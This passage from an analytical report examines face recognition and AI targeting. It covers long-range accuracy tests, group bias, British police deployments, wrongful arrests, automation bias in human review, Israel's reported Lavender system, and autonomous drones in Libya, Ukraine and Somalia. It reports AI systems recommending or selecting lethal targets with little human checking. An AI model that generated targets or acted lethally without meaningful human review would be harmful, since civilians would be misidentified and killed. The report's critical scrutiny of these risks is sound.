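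The average face that Komaty and colleagues recorded at 100 metres without zoom was even smaller than Grother's example. They set their thresholds to produce false match rates of 1% or 0.1% on a separate, standard collection of photographs. They report that the best algorithms matched about 80% of volunteers from the ground at a false match rate of 1%, but that rate was measured on the standard photographs. The false match rate on the tiny faces may have been higher. An army would run the same risk if it took a threshold that was safe for passport photographs and used it on drone video.

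Grother advises keeping such abnormal images away from the network. A system could refuse to search any face below a minimum size or beyond a maximum angle, and report no result. It would miss some matches but need no new technology, so it is hard to see how a force could call this infeasible. The minimum size would have to come from tests of the particular algorithm, since the four in the Swiss experiment failed in different ways.

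NIST's way of counting false alarms can understate the risk. Its false alarm rate is a share of all the strangers in the video, including those whose faces the software never found, so in very poor footage the rate may be low partly because the software found few faces to check. If the army later fits a better camera and keeps the same threshold, the software will find more faces and could raise more false alarms. NIST also counts each stranger at most once per clip, however many times the software matches that person. A drone that watches a street for a day produces many clips, and a man who lives there could be falsely matched in each of them.

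The small size of the tests limits how low a false match rate they can establish. Even if FarSight's developers compared all 1,619 tracks with a watchlist that did not include the person shown, a false alarm rate of 1% would mean only about 16 false alarms. The threshold would then depend on the 16 or so tracks most easily mistaken for someone on the list, and several of these might show the same person, so the test could not establish a much lower rate.

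An attacker can also lose the right person after a correct match. Liu and colleagues show three people crossing in front of a camera. After they overlap, a standard tracking program gives one person's label to another, so any name attached to that label would move too. FarSight's tracker avoided the error in that example. NIST's video evaluation might not reveal such a switch, because it scores a clip as a success if it contains one correct identification. That is sensible for a security camera, but a missile may arrive many seconds after the match, so an army would also need to measure how often the label stays on the right person until impact.

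### Poor images and differences between groups

Even with good portraits, false match rates differ by sex, age and origin. The tests described here do not show whether poor images widen or narrow those gaps, which is important for an army to know. Hom and colleagues, Liu and colleagues, and Komaty and colleagues all give results only for their subjects as a whole. The Swiss team recorded the age, sex and skin colour of its volunteers so that others could study fairness, but most of them had light skin, and 70 people are too few to divide into many groups.

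Some effects are predictable. Careless exposure already costs dark-skinned faces detail at close range, and a distant face has little to spare, so misses for that group would probably rise. The effect on false matches is less certain, but a calculation shows why it matters. Take the Innovatrics algorithm's false match rates on portraits of young men, 1 in 24,000 for Poles and 1 in 1,550 for Ghanaians. Suppose that a poor camera multiplies both by ten, an invented figure. If the watchlist contains 500 young men from the same country as the passer-by and the algorithm compares them one at a time, the false alarm rates change as follows:

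| Passer-by | Good image | Poor image |
|---|---|---|
| Polish man | 2% | 19% |
| Ghanaian man | 28% | 96% |

The ratio between the two groups shrinks from about 13 to 5, so the poor camera would look fairer in a report that gave only ratios, even though almost every Ghanaian man who walked past would set off an alarm. If poor images affected one group's false match rate more than the other's, the result could be worse or better for that group. Finding out would require recording people from several groups at the same distances, angles and light levels, and reporting both kinds of error for every combination.

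### What volunteers cannot show about people in war

*Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (2024), a study from the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes a growing gap between how systems perform in research settings and in their intended use. The laboratory therefore organised its tests by mission, comparing five systems on tasks such as recognition from drones, through turbulence or without a full view of the face, at distances of up to 500 metres and angles of up to 30 degrees. An army can copy this approach, which is much better than relying on a general accuracy figure, although the people in such tests are still volunteers.

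Test volunteers have no reason to hide, but a fighter who expects drones overhead may wear a scarf, keep his head down or stay under cover. NIST expressly excluded the detection of evasion from its video evaluation. Hiding mostly causes the system to miss fighters, but it also increases the proportion of civilians among the faces a drone can search. An operator who responds to the misses by lowering the match threshold will expose those civilians to more false matches.

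An army's watchlist would also be worse than the ones in these tests. Komaty and colleagues enrolled and filmed their volunteers in sessions several weeks apart, and BRIAR's organisers photographed theirs from many angles. An army might have one picture of a man, taken years earlier. To recognise his gait, the army would need video of him walking. Komaty and colleagues regard such video as practically impossible to collect when people register remotely, and used ordinary surveillance footage instead. An army could do the same only if someone had already identified the man in that footage correctly.

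War also changes people's bodies and surroundings. Grother lists injury, ageing and very poor image quality among the remaining causes of error. People walk differently when they are wounded, carrying a rifle or climbing over rubble. Smoke and dust hide faces in ways that the rain and cloud in the Swiss experiment did not. People sheltering together are often relatives, which can cause false matches that tests on individually recruited volunteers largely leave out.

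Despite these differences, range tests still have some value, especially when a system fails them. If software cannot recognise cooperative people at 650 metres through a long lens, an army has little reason to expect it to recognise fighters at that distance. In *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset*, which describes the BRIAR footage, Oak Ridge's Jager, Cornett and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that recognition "still suffers greatly" at extreme distances and from drones. A good result is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the system can work when people behave as the volunteers did.

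Giving the final decision to a person may not make up for a poor image. According to the survey of aerial recognition, humans also find it very challenging to identify people from such footage. A reviewer who receives a face 18 pixels wide has no more detail than the software had.

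## Police use, and experiments on whether people catch false matches

Police forces run face recognition on crowds in ordinary streets, and officers look at each match before acting on it. Their records are therefore the best evidence of how the technology and its human check work together outside a laboratory. In Britain, cameras now flag the wrong person very rarely. The human check has been less reliable. US police have jailed people after false matches, even though other evidence should have ruled them out, and most people in experiments are bad at comparing unfamiliar faces.

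### Live face recognition in Britain

Police mount cameras on a parked van or on lampposts, and software compares every passing face with a watchlist. A match alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person. According to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, British police forces scanned 8.6 million faces in a year, up from 4.7 million the year before.

London's police scanned more than three million faces between September 2024 and September 2025 and made 962 arrests. The system wrongly flagged ten people. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) says officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the other six for under five minutes each, and arrested none. So in six of the ten cases, officers could not settle the matter by looking at the pictures and had to talk to the person.

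BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reported that eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends on what share of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If half were, chance alone would put eight or more Black people among ten false alerts about 5.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off for significance. If 30% were, this would happen about 0.2% of the time. A real difference could also come from the make-up of the watchlist.

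The force also tried fixed cameras in Croydon, in south London, for six months. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports 173 arrests there, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports one false alert. On the railways, the British Transport Police had scanned over 330,000 faces by June 2026, with one false alert and no correct ones, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The table compares these results. The last column assumes that each arrest followed a separate correct alert.

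| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Faces per false alert | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, year to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | about 300,000 | about 1% at most |
| Croydon cameras | over 470,000 | 1 | about 470,000 | about 0.6% at most |
| Railway stations, to June 2026 | over 330,000 | 1 | about 330,000 | 100% |

The railway system was about as accurate per face scanned as the others, but its only alert was wrong. The error rate per face measures a passer-by's risk of being flagged, but an officer who has just received an alert, or a commander deciding whether to fire on a match, needs the error rate per alert. That rate depends on how many wanted people walk past, so an army cannot use a police force's figure as its own. By the end of the railway trial, the cameras had scanned more than 500,000 faces at a cost of £320,000. There was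 still only one false match, and no arrest had come directly from the technology, according to Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

In London, the share of alerts that were false also fell, from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025, according to deployment records cited by the South East Londoner. These figures don't include wanted people who passed the cameras unnoticed, because the police never learn of them. Measuring how many are missed requires a test with volunteers.

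### The National Physical Laboratory's tests

The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested Corsight's software on video from 2022, in which 401 actors, extras and police cadets walked past police cameras among real crowds in London and Cardiff. At a threshold that some forces have used, the software found people on the watchlist on 89% of their walks. With 18,000 photographs on the watchlist, the laboratory expected one false alarm for every 5,700 people who weren't on it.

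NPL calculated that figure from a test with a much longer list of 180,000 photographs. It recorded seven false alarms in about 4,000 walks, then divided the rate by ten. Dividing is reasonable at such low rates, but three people set off all seven alarms, and different volunteers might have produced a very different figure.

The small numbers also weaken NPL's finding that the software was equitable at this threshold, because NPL based it on the lack of a statistically significant difference between groups. With seven false alarms, only a very large difference would have been significant. At a lower threshold there were 48 false alarms, and against the long list the rate was 5% for Black women and zero for white women.

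A field test in Essex found a much higher miss rate. University of Cambridge researchers recruited nearly 200 people to walk past the cameras during a police deployment, and the system found only about half of those on the watchlist, according to Vibe 107.6's *Essex Police pauses use of live facial recognition cameras*. Essex Police (2026) names Corsight as its supplier, though the version and settings may have differed from those NPL tested. NPL's volunteers had walked on sunny days and were told not to look down at their phones. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the Essex system was also significantly more likely to identify Black people than others. The force paused its use of the system and now believes that an updated algorithm has corrected the problem.

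The largest differences appeared in searches that police make after a crime. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the software that British forces use to search about 19 million custody photographs. Its test database held roughly 180,000 photographs, about 30,000 from each of six groups defined by sex and ethnicity, so unequal group sizes in the database cannot explain the gaps.

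| Group | False alarms at threshold 0.8 | Misses at 0.8 | Misses at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White people | 0.04% | 1.3% | 8.7% |
| Asian people | 4.0% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 1.1% | 17.0% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 0.6% | 9.9% |

At 0.9, no group had false alarms, but misses became unequal across groups instead. The software dates from 2020, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that the maker has since improved it several times.

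British police returned to the more permissive setting despite knowing about the bias. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of it in September 2024 and raised the threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, says in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it learned of the bias only about a year later.

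The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) answers that the software makes no decisions. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must compare the faces and look for other evidence. The department has also bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. But the reversal left human reviewers to catch errors that a stricter threshold would have prevented. An army short of targets would feel the same pressure to lower its threshold.

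### Wrongful arrests and the checks that failed

By March 2026, US police had made at least nine documented wrongful arrests, most of them of Black people, after mistaken face matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. In each case someone could have compared the faces and checked other evidence before the arrest.

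Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in custody over an assault he did not commit. The search image was a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face that could not be expected to produce a reliable identification, and police had no corroborating evidence. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking and held her for 11 hours, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. A Tennessee grandmother spent nearly six months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited, and lost her home because she could not pay her bills.

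A closer look at the faces might not have saved any of them, because the software had selected people who resembled the suspects. A visible pregnancy or proof of being in another state would have been better evidence. Asking a witness can make matters worse. If police put the person the software selected in a line-up, the witness may also pick that person because they look like the culprit. The Federation reports that some officers also made suggestive remarks that prompted witnesses to confirm a match.

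The count of nine is a minimum, because a defendant may never learn that face recognition led to the arrest. It also cannot be turned into an error rate. New York's police alone made 2,878 arrests from face recognition in five years, and nobody has checked how many of those were mistaken.

British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the custody database by November 2025, although according to SC Media, campaigners later complained about a man wrongly arrested after a face match. In London, a live facial recognition camera wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, to someone on the watchlist. Officers did not arrest him, but they held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest. They continued to rely on the match although he showed them several identity documents, which were better evidence of who he was.

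### How well people compare unfamiliar faces

People recognise their friends from poor pictures, which may make them overconfident about recognising strangers. In *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video* (1999), Burton, Wilson and colleagues tested recognition using security-camera footage of university lecturers. Viewers who knew the lecturers recognised them very well, but those who didn't performed poorly. Police officers with experience of forensic identification did no better than other strangers.

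People make mistakes in matching faces even when the photographs are good. *The Glasgow Face Matching Test* (Burton, White and McNeill, 2010) uses pairs of clear frontal portraits taken minutes apart with two cameras. Volunteers judged about 90% of the pairs correctly in the full test and 81% in a shorter version made of harder pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Daily practice does not seem to make people much better at catching false matches. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues had Australian passport officers compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else, and the more experienced officers were no more accurate.

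Checking the results of a search is harder still, because the software has already picked out the strangers who look most like the person sought. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, showed people lists of candidates from a passport database. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system daily did about as badly, but a group of highly trained examiners did 20 percentage points better.

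The best human results come from *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018). The researchers gave 184 people 20 very difficult pairs of face images and measured how reliably each person rated the matching pairs as more similar than the others. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. The median was 0.93 for forensic face examiners, 0.76 for fingerprint examiners and 0.68 for students, while the best of four algorithms scored 0.96. Averaging one examiner's ratings with that algorithm's scores was more accurate than using either alone or combining two examiners. But the examiners could use their own tools and take up to three months, which a reviewer with seconds to check a drone's match cannot do, however well trained.

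### Where the figure of 97.53% comes from

Defenders of face recognition in targeted killings use 97.53% as their benchmark for human accuracy. The figure comes from *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009). It became widely known in 2014, when Facebook's researchers compared it with their DeepFace system's score of 97.35% on the same test.

Kumar and colleagues showed online workers 6,000 pairs of news photographs from the web, half of the same person and half of two different people. Ten workers judged each pair, and the researchers combined their answers. The combined answers were right 97.53% of the time with closely cropped faces and 99.20% with the whole photographs. When the researchers hid the faces, accuracy was still 94.27%, so the workers could judge most pairs correctly from hair, clothing and background alone. Many of the people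 pictured were celebrities whom the workers may have recognised.

The figure therefore measures the pooled judgement of ten people looking at press photographs, some of which showed familiar faces. A single reviewer comparing two strangers would probably do worse, as the passport officers did.

A bigger problem is that half of the test pairs matched, whereas almost nobody in a crowd is the target. Suppose one wanted man stands among 10,000 strangers. A checker who rejected every face would be right more than 99.99% of the time, which is better than 97.53%, but would never find him. If a checker made the errors in Kumar's test equally often on matching and non-matching pairs, comparing every stranger with the man's photograph would produce about 247 false matches. Even at its false match rate for young Ghanaian men in NIST's tests, the Innovatrics algorithm would produce about six or seven.

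A single accuracy figure hides this difference because it combines false matches with misses. It also predicts field performance poorly. Google's FaceNet scored 99.63% on the same web photographs in 2015, well above the supposed human level, but in NIST's video evaluation that year, the best algorithms missed between 9% and 62% of the people on the watchlist, depending on the footage. An army deciding whether a human check is worth keeping would need to measure, on pictures from its own cameras, how many of the software's false matches its reviewers reject and how many correct matches they wrongly reject.

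### How a suggested answer changes the check

Automation bias also affects face matching. In *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike two faces were, and told some of them that a computer or a person had already judged the pair "same" or "different". Volunteers were more willing to call the faces a match if the label was "same" and less willing if it was "different". The effect was the same whether the label supposedly came from a computer or a person, so an analyst's verdict could mislead the next reviewer as easily as a computer's.

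In five experiments in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (2023), Carragher and Hancock gave participants the answers of a face-matching algorithm that was more than 90% accurate. Participants did better with these answers than without them, but never as well as the algorithm alone. They overruled many of its correct answers and often accepted its mistakes, even on pairs of faces that people usually find easy.

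Better software may make reviewers less alert by making false matches rarer. Papesh and Goldinger showed in *Infrequent Identity Mismatches Are Frequently Undetected* (2014) that people overlook more false pairs when only 10% of the pairs are false than when half are. Letting them take a second look did not solve the problem. A London officer who sees about one false alert in 180 has even less reason to expect the next alert to be wrong.

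Studies of military tasks have found similar results, though few of the participants were soldiers. In Holbrook and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), volunteers played drone operators. They briefly saw images labelled as enemies or civilians, then decided from memory whether to fire on one shown without its label. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When it disagreed, the volunteers changed their minds well over half the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

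In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Those who knew only a little about AI were most prone to over-rely on it, and those who knew more were less prone to do so. Training might help, but it has to teach operators when a system fails. In 2003, US Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system worked largely automatically and that its operators had been trained to trust its software.

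### When a second look adds evidence

Suppose software wrongly flags 100 strangers. If reviewers accepted false pairs as often as the Australian passport officers did, they would accept 14 of the 100. But the officers were not checking faces that software had picked for their resemblance to the target. If reviewers accepted half of such faces, 50 strangers would remain flagged. Human review still helps, but much less than multiplying the two error rates would suggest, because a face that the software wrongly matches is also more likely to fool a reviewer.

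The gain that Phillips and colleagues found depended on the examiners rating the faces without seeing the algorithm's scores. The researchers combined the two sets of results afterwards. An armed force could copy this by hiding the software's score and verdict from the reviewer, and by showing several similar faces instead of one proposed match. It could also slip known false matches into the reviewers' work and count how many they catch, much as airports insert pictures of weapons into X-ray scans to test their screeners.

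Evidence that does not come from the face is even more useful. Someone who knows the target well may recognise him in a picture where a trained stranger would not. His height, his phone's location or a report that he is in another city can contradict a match. But this evidence has to be independent of the match, or confirmation bias may lead analysts to interpret whatever the man does as confirming it.

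### What carries over to war

The lawyers who defend face recognition in targeting object that peacetime policing differs from combat in law and circumstances, and they are right that limits on police use do not automatically bind an army. But military service does not make people better at comparing strangers' faces, and haste and fatigue are likely to make them worse. An armed force could also do what Britain's police chiefs did and return to a matching threshold that produced more leads and more errors. Officers in Gaza reportedly approved targets within seconds, which suggests that having a human in the process does not guarantee a careful check.

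British false alert rates are harder to apply to military use. Police choose where to put their cameras, film people from close by and often have good custody photographs for comparison. A drone's pictures are usually worse, and the photographs on its watchlist may be too. The police evidence applies fairly well to checkpoints, the nearest military equivalent, where soldiers can stand close to a person and ask for documents. Thompson's case is a warning that the soldiers may disbelieve those documents.

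London's system wrongly flagged ten people in a year, and six of them walked away after a short conversation with an officer. In an air strike, a drone crew could not have questioned them and would have had to recognise the mistakes from the pictures and any other intelligence it had.

An arrest can also be partly undone. Courts released Gatlin and the Tennessee grandmother, although he had lost 17 months and she had lost her home. A strike allows no such correction, so before firing, the attacker has to find a substitute for any conversation, alibi search or second opinion that would have cleared the person. If the target poses no immediate threat, that may mean waiting for identification by someone who knows him or by a source that doesn't rely on his face.

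## What is known of biometric targeting in wars

Unlike police forces, armed forces rarely publish figures such as how many faces they scan and how many alerts were false. The evidence from wars therefore consists of separate accounts by soldiers, journalists, manufacturers and officials, many of whom are anonymous or have an interest in what others believe about the technology.

### Biometric records in Iraq and Afghanistan

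The US Defense Department tested biometric equipment in Afghanistan in 2002 and in Iraqi detention centres in 2003, according to Djanegara, an anthropologist who studied the programme with the campaign group Privacy International. Commanders wanted to tell insurgents from civilians. The department later required fingerprints, facial photographs and DNA from all its detainees worldwide. Djanegara criticises the department for building the programme before assessing its effect on human rights, and writes that the programme's present use remains unclear.

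In a 2020 post for the Lieber Institute, Zwanenburg describes patrols and checkpoint guards scanning the people they met. A guard can repeat the scan or question the person, so the immediate result of a false match is usually detention.

Zwanenburg also writes that armed forces have "reportedly" used voice recognition in drone strikes. This is weak evidence, because the post doesn't identify a strike, give an error rate, or explain whether voice matches were used to find new targets or to confirm people analysts had already found. The practice is plausible, since a force that intercepts a call has a recording to compare and may also be able to locate the phone. But a voice match identifies the person who was speaking during the call, and someone else may be holding the phone by the time a missile arrives.

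### Face recognition at checkpoints in Gaza

The best-documented military use of face recognition is Israel's in Gaza. The main account, a March 2024 New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database, relies on Israeli intelligence officers, military officials and soldiers. They said the army first used the technology to look for hostages whom Hamas had seized on 7 October 2023. After the ground offensive began, the army increasingly used it to find people with ties to Hamas or other armed groups. Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, runs the programme. Four officers said it relies on software from Corsight, which also supplies Essex Police. The programme also uses Google Photos.

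Other observers support parts of this account. Andersin's article for the Lieber Institute cites a UN report from November 2023 that soldiers made displaced people show identity cards and undergo what appeared to be a face scan. Forensic Architecture, a research group, identified permanent and temporary checkpoints with remotely controlled biometric cameras.

One officer told the New York Times that the technology had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted Hamas militants. According to the Jerusalem Post's summary of the Times report, soldiers detained the poet Mosab Abu Toha after the technology identified him, and allegedly beat and interrogated him for two days before returning him to Gaza. It is unclear whether the software mistook him for someone else or correctly matched him to a record that should not have existed.

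The officer's admission is good evidence that mistakes happened, because it came from inside the army and made the army look bad. It does not show how often they happened, which would require knowing how many people were scanned, how many were flagged and the result of checking each flagged person.

The New York Times reported that the programme could pick people out of crowds and grainy drone footage. According to the Jerusalem Post, Corsight's website says its software needs less than half of a face, and the company's president wrote that it works from "extreme angles, even from drones, darkness, poor quality". Both claims come from the seller, and the National Physical Laboratory's test of the software did not involve drones.

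### How Lavender is reported to work

Lavender, the Israeli system for recommending human targets, is a different technology. Abraham (2024) described it in *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 based on interviews with Israeli intelligence officers. Its developers trained it on data about people already labelled as Hamas members. It then looked for similar patterns among everyone else in Gaza and scored each person from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The reported inputs include communication patterns, names and nicknames, and devices that militants had previously used.

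According to the investigation, Lavender produced at least 37,000 recommendations in the first six weeks of the war. Another system, called Where's Daddy?, tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted the army when those people went home. In some cases the army then bombed the house while the family was inside.

Face recognition and Lavender may be connected, but nobody has shown that they are. Andersin notes that outsiders do not know exactly which data Lavender uses. In 2023 a commander in Unit 8200 said that the unit could locate "dangerous" people from a list of individuals entered into a system, and Andersin infers that the army may be using face recognition as an input. If so, a match at a checkpoint could have raised someone's score, or drone footage could have helped to confirm the location of a man Lavender had marked. The published accounts show that face recognition led to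 detentions and that Lavender's recommendations led to strikes, but none identifies a strike based on a face match.

### Where the 10% error rate comes from

Ynet reports that the army's intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's results and concluded that 90% were accurate, and that the army then approved extensive use of the system. The 90% figure comes from the army, through unnamed officers. If it held for all 37,000 recommendations, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 people.

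The 10% is a proportion of the people flagged, just as the police figure is a proportion of alerts. A false match rate of 10% would be far worse, because it would apply to every comparison with an innocent person.

The figure is weak evidence. The unit apparently checked Lavender's output against its own intelligence, so if that intelligence wrongly connected a man to Hamas, the unit would have counted the error as a success. It also seems to have counted an answer as accurate if the person belonged to one of the groups, though some members may be civilians under the law of armed conflict. If officers later widened the definition of an operative, as they reportedly did, an earlier sample would no longer represent the people being marked. Sampling error is probably a smaller problem. In a sample of 300 people, for example, 30 errors would be consistent with a true error rate of about 7% to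 14%.

An army that expects one recommendation in ten to be wrong could still use the list safely if analysts investigated every name, but the officers described much quicker checks. Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes the investigation's account that, early in the war, officers could adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had chosen someone. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the person was male. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

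Checking a target's sex catches a mistake only when the software has marked a woman. It cannot detect that a man is a police officer or merely shares a fighter's name. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, quotes the targeting officer in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) as telling the investigation that he handled dozens of targets a day and had "zero added-value as a human". Officers reportedly followed this practice for junior militants, so his account does not show how they approved strikes on commanders.

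### The Israeli military's denials

The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement to The Guardian, the IDF said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The IDF also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions.

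Parts of the two accounts are compatible. Officers may have ignored an existing directive, and a database may hold scores that some people treat as a list of targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the army does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. But the accounts contradict each other about prediction, because one describes a score for the likelihood that someone belongs to Hamas, and the army says it does not produce such a score.

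The officers had first-hand knowledge of the work, but readers cannot check who they are or how typical their experience was. The army holds the records but has a strong interest in denying the claims. Approval logs would settle much of the dispute, since they should show how long each officer spent on each name and which evidence the officer opened.

Another Israeli dataset cannot be used to measure Lavender's accuracy either. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes a military intelligence database of 47,653 people whom the army considers active in the two groups' military wings. The army confirmed that the database exists. Israel Hayom's *How 3 outlets distorted Gaza casualty data* (2025) summarises the claim as being that about 53,000 people had been killed, and that the database listed about 8,900 of its entries as certainly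 or probably dead. +972 and its partners counted the other 83% of the dead as civilians.

Israel Hayom calls this a distortion of the data. Subtraction does count fighters missing from the database as civilians, which would make the figure too high, but it also leaves out civilians wrongly listed as fighters, which would make it too low. Correcting these errors would not show how many civilians the army selected by mistake, because the dead include bystanders whom nobody selected.

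### The Kargu and its maker's claims

The Turkish company STM makes the Kargu-2, a small four-rotor drone that carries an explosive charge and destroys itself when it attacks. STM and the Turkish press have said that it can recognise faces, but these claims are not evidence that anyone has used the feature. If the drone could recognise faces reliably and attack without an order, it would be the kind of weapon that most concerns the Red Cross.

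The best-known claim about the Kargu-2's use comes from a UN panel of experts on Libya. The panel reported in 2021 that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had hunted retreating fighters in 2020 with drones and autonomous weapons, including the Kargu-2. It said the weapons' programming let them attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not describe a face match or clearly establish that a Kargu had killed anyone while acting autonomously. The chief executive of STM, the drone's manufacturer, replied that it cannot attack unless an operator orders it to.

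Face recognition would also have been of little use in that attack. To use it, the Tripoli forces would have needed photographs of individual soldiers in a retreating column, and they had no obvious reason to care which of them they hit. Face recognition makes more sense for killing a particular commander.

### Autonomous drones in Ukraine

In June 2026 a Ukrainian drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, described an attack in which no human chose the targets. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that Ukraine sent ten AI-controlled drones to the front line in 2024. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that they killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut. According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy said the drones had no video feed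 or other link to their operators and would kill everything they saw in the area. His company has not repeated the trial.

This account depends heavily on a man who sells drones. Even if it is accurate, the attack involved no biometrics, because the drones only had to detect people or vehicles. Whether the attack respected distinction therefore depended on what the operators knew before the launch about who was in the area.

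On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone reportedly killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine: a 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48. In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) cites Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators who said that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where its software would choose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The drone hit a wall on the way and exploded.

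Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out why the investigators believe the drone was autonomous. It flew in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. The drones carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and each had a small Nvidia computer. The computer was not encrypted, so the investigators could examine its terrain images and the code for the types of target it should recognise. Reporters photographed the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed which computer they showed. The published photographs do not show the drone that killed the three people.

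The physical evidence indicates that the drone probably operated autonomously, although that evidence comes from one side in the war. Nothing in these accounts suggests that biometrics played any part. The investigators found software for recognising objects such as propane tanks, and the drone did not select its victims by their faces or even as people. They seem to have died because its navigation failed. The operators' choice of a petrol station as the target is a more obvious problem for distinction, because a petrol station is normally a civilian object.

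In Russian-annexed Crimea, Ukraine is also testing drones that select their own targets, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. No deaths from those attacks had been reported by August 2026. The Nvidia computers cost only a few hundred dollars and can probably run a simple face recognition program, as a phone does.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia after the arrival of targeting AI

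Project Maven, a Pentagon programme, uses AI to find and track objects in images from drones, satellites and other sensors. In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published an investigation of what happened after the US military introduced it in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), relying on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle Airbase, where US special forces were stationed.

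Maven does not appear to have identified individuals. An attack in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, shows its limits. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), The Intercept's version of the investigation, reports that Maven detected a vehicle about 300 metres from the raid that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore an arm off a third, Barakat. He said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never published the results of a second review. On this account, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show whether the people in it were fighters.

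Airwars compared its records of alleged US strikes in Somalia from the two years before Maven arrived with those from the two years after. The table shows the counts, taken from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike calculated from them.

| Airwars' records for Somalia | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
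| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. Maven could still have contributed to the increase, because one of its purposes was to find more targets faster, and this could have led to more strikes even if each one was no more dangerous to civilians.

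The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians is less certain. The fractions correspond to about 9 of the 64 earlier strikes and about 31 of the 153 later ones. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance would produce a difference that large about a quarter of the time.

Other changes happened at nearly the same time. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the near-certainty standard for strikes there and allowed officers lower in the chain of command to approve them. The military also made more use of private contractors. The Intercept's article names all these factors.

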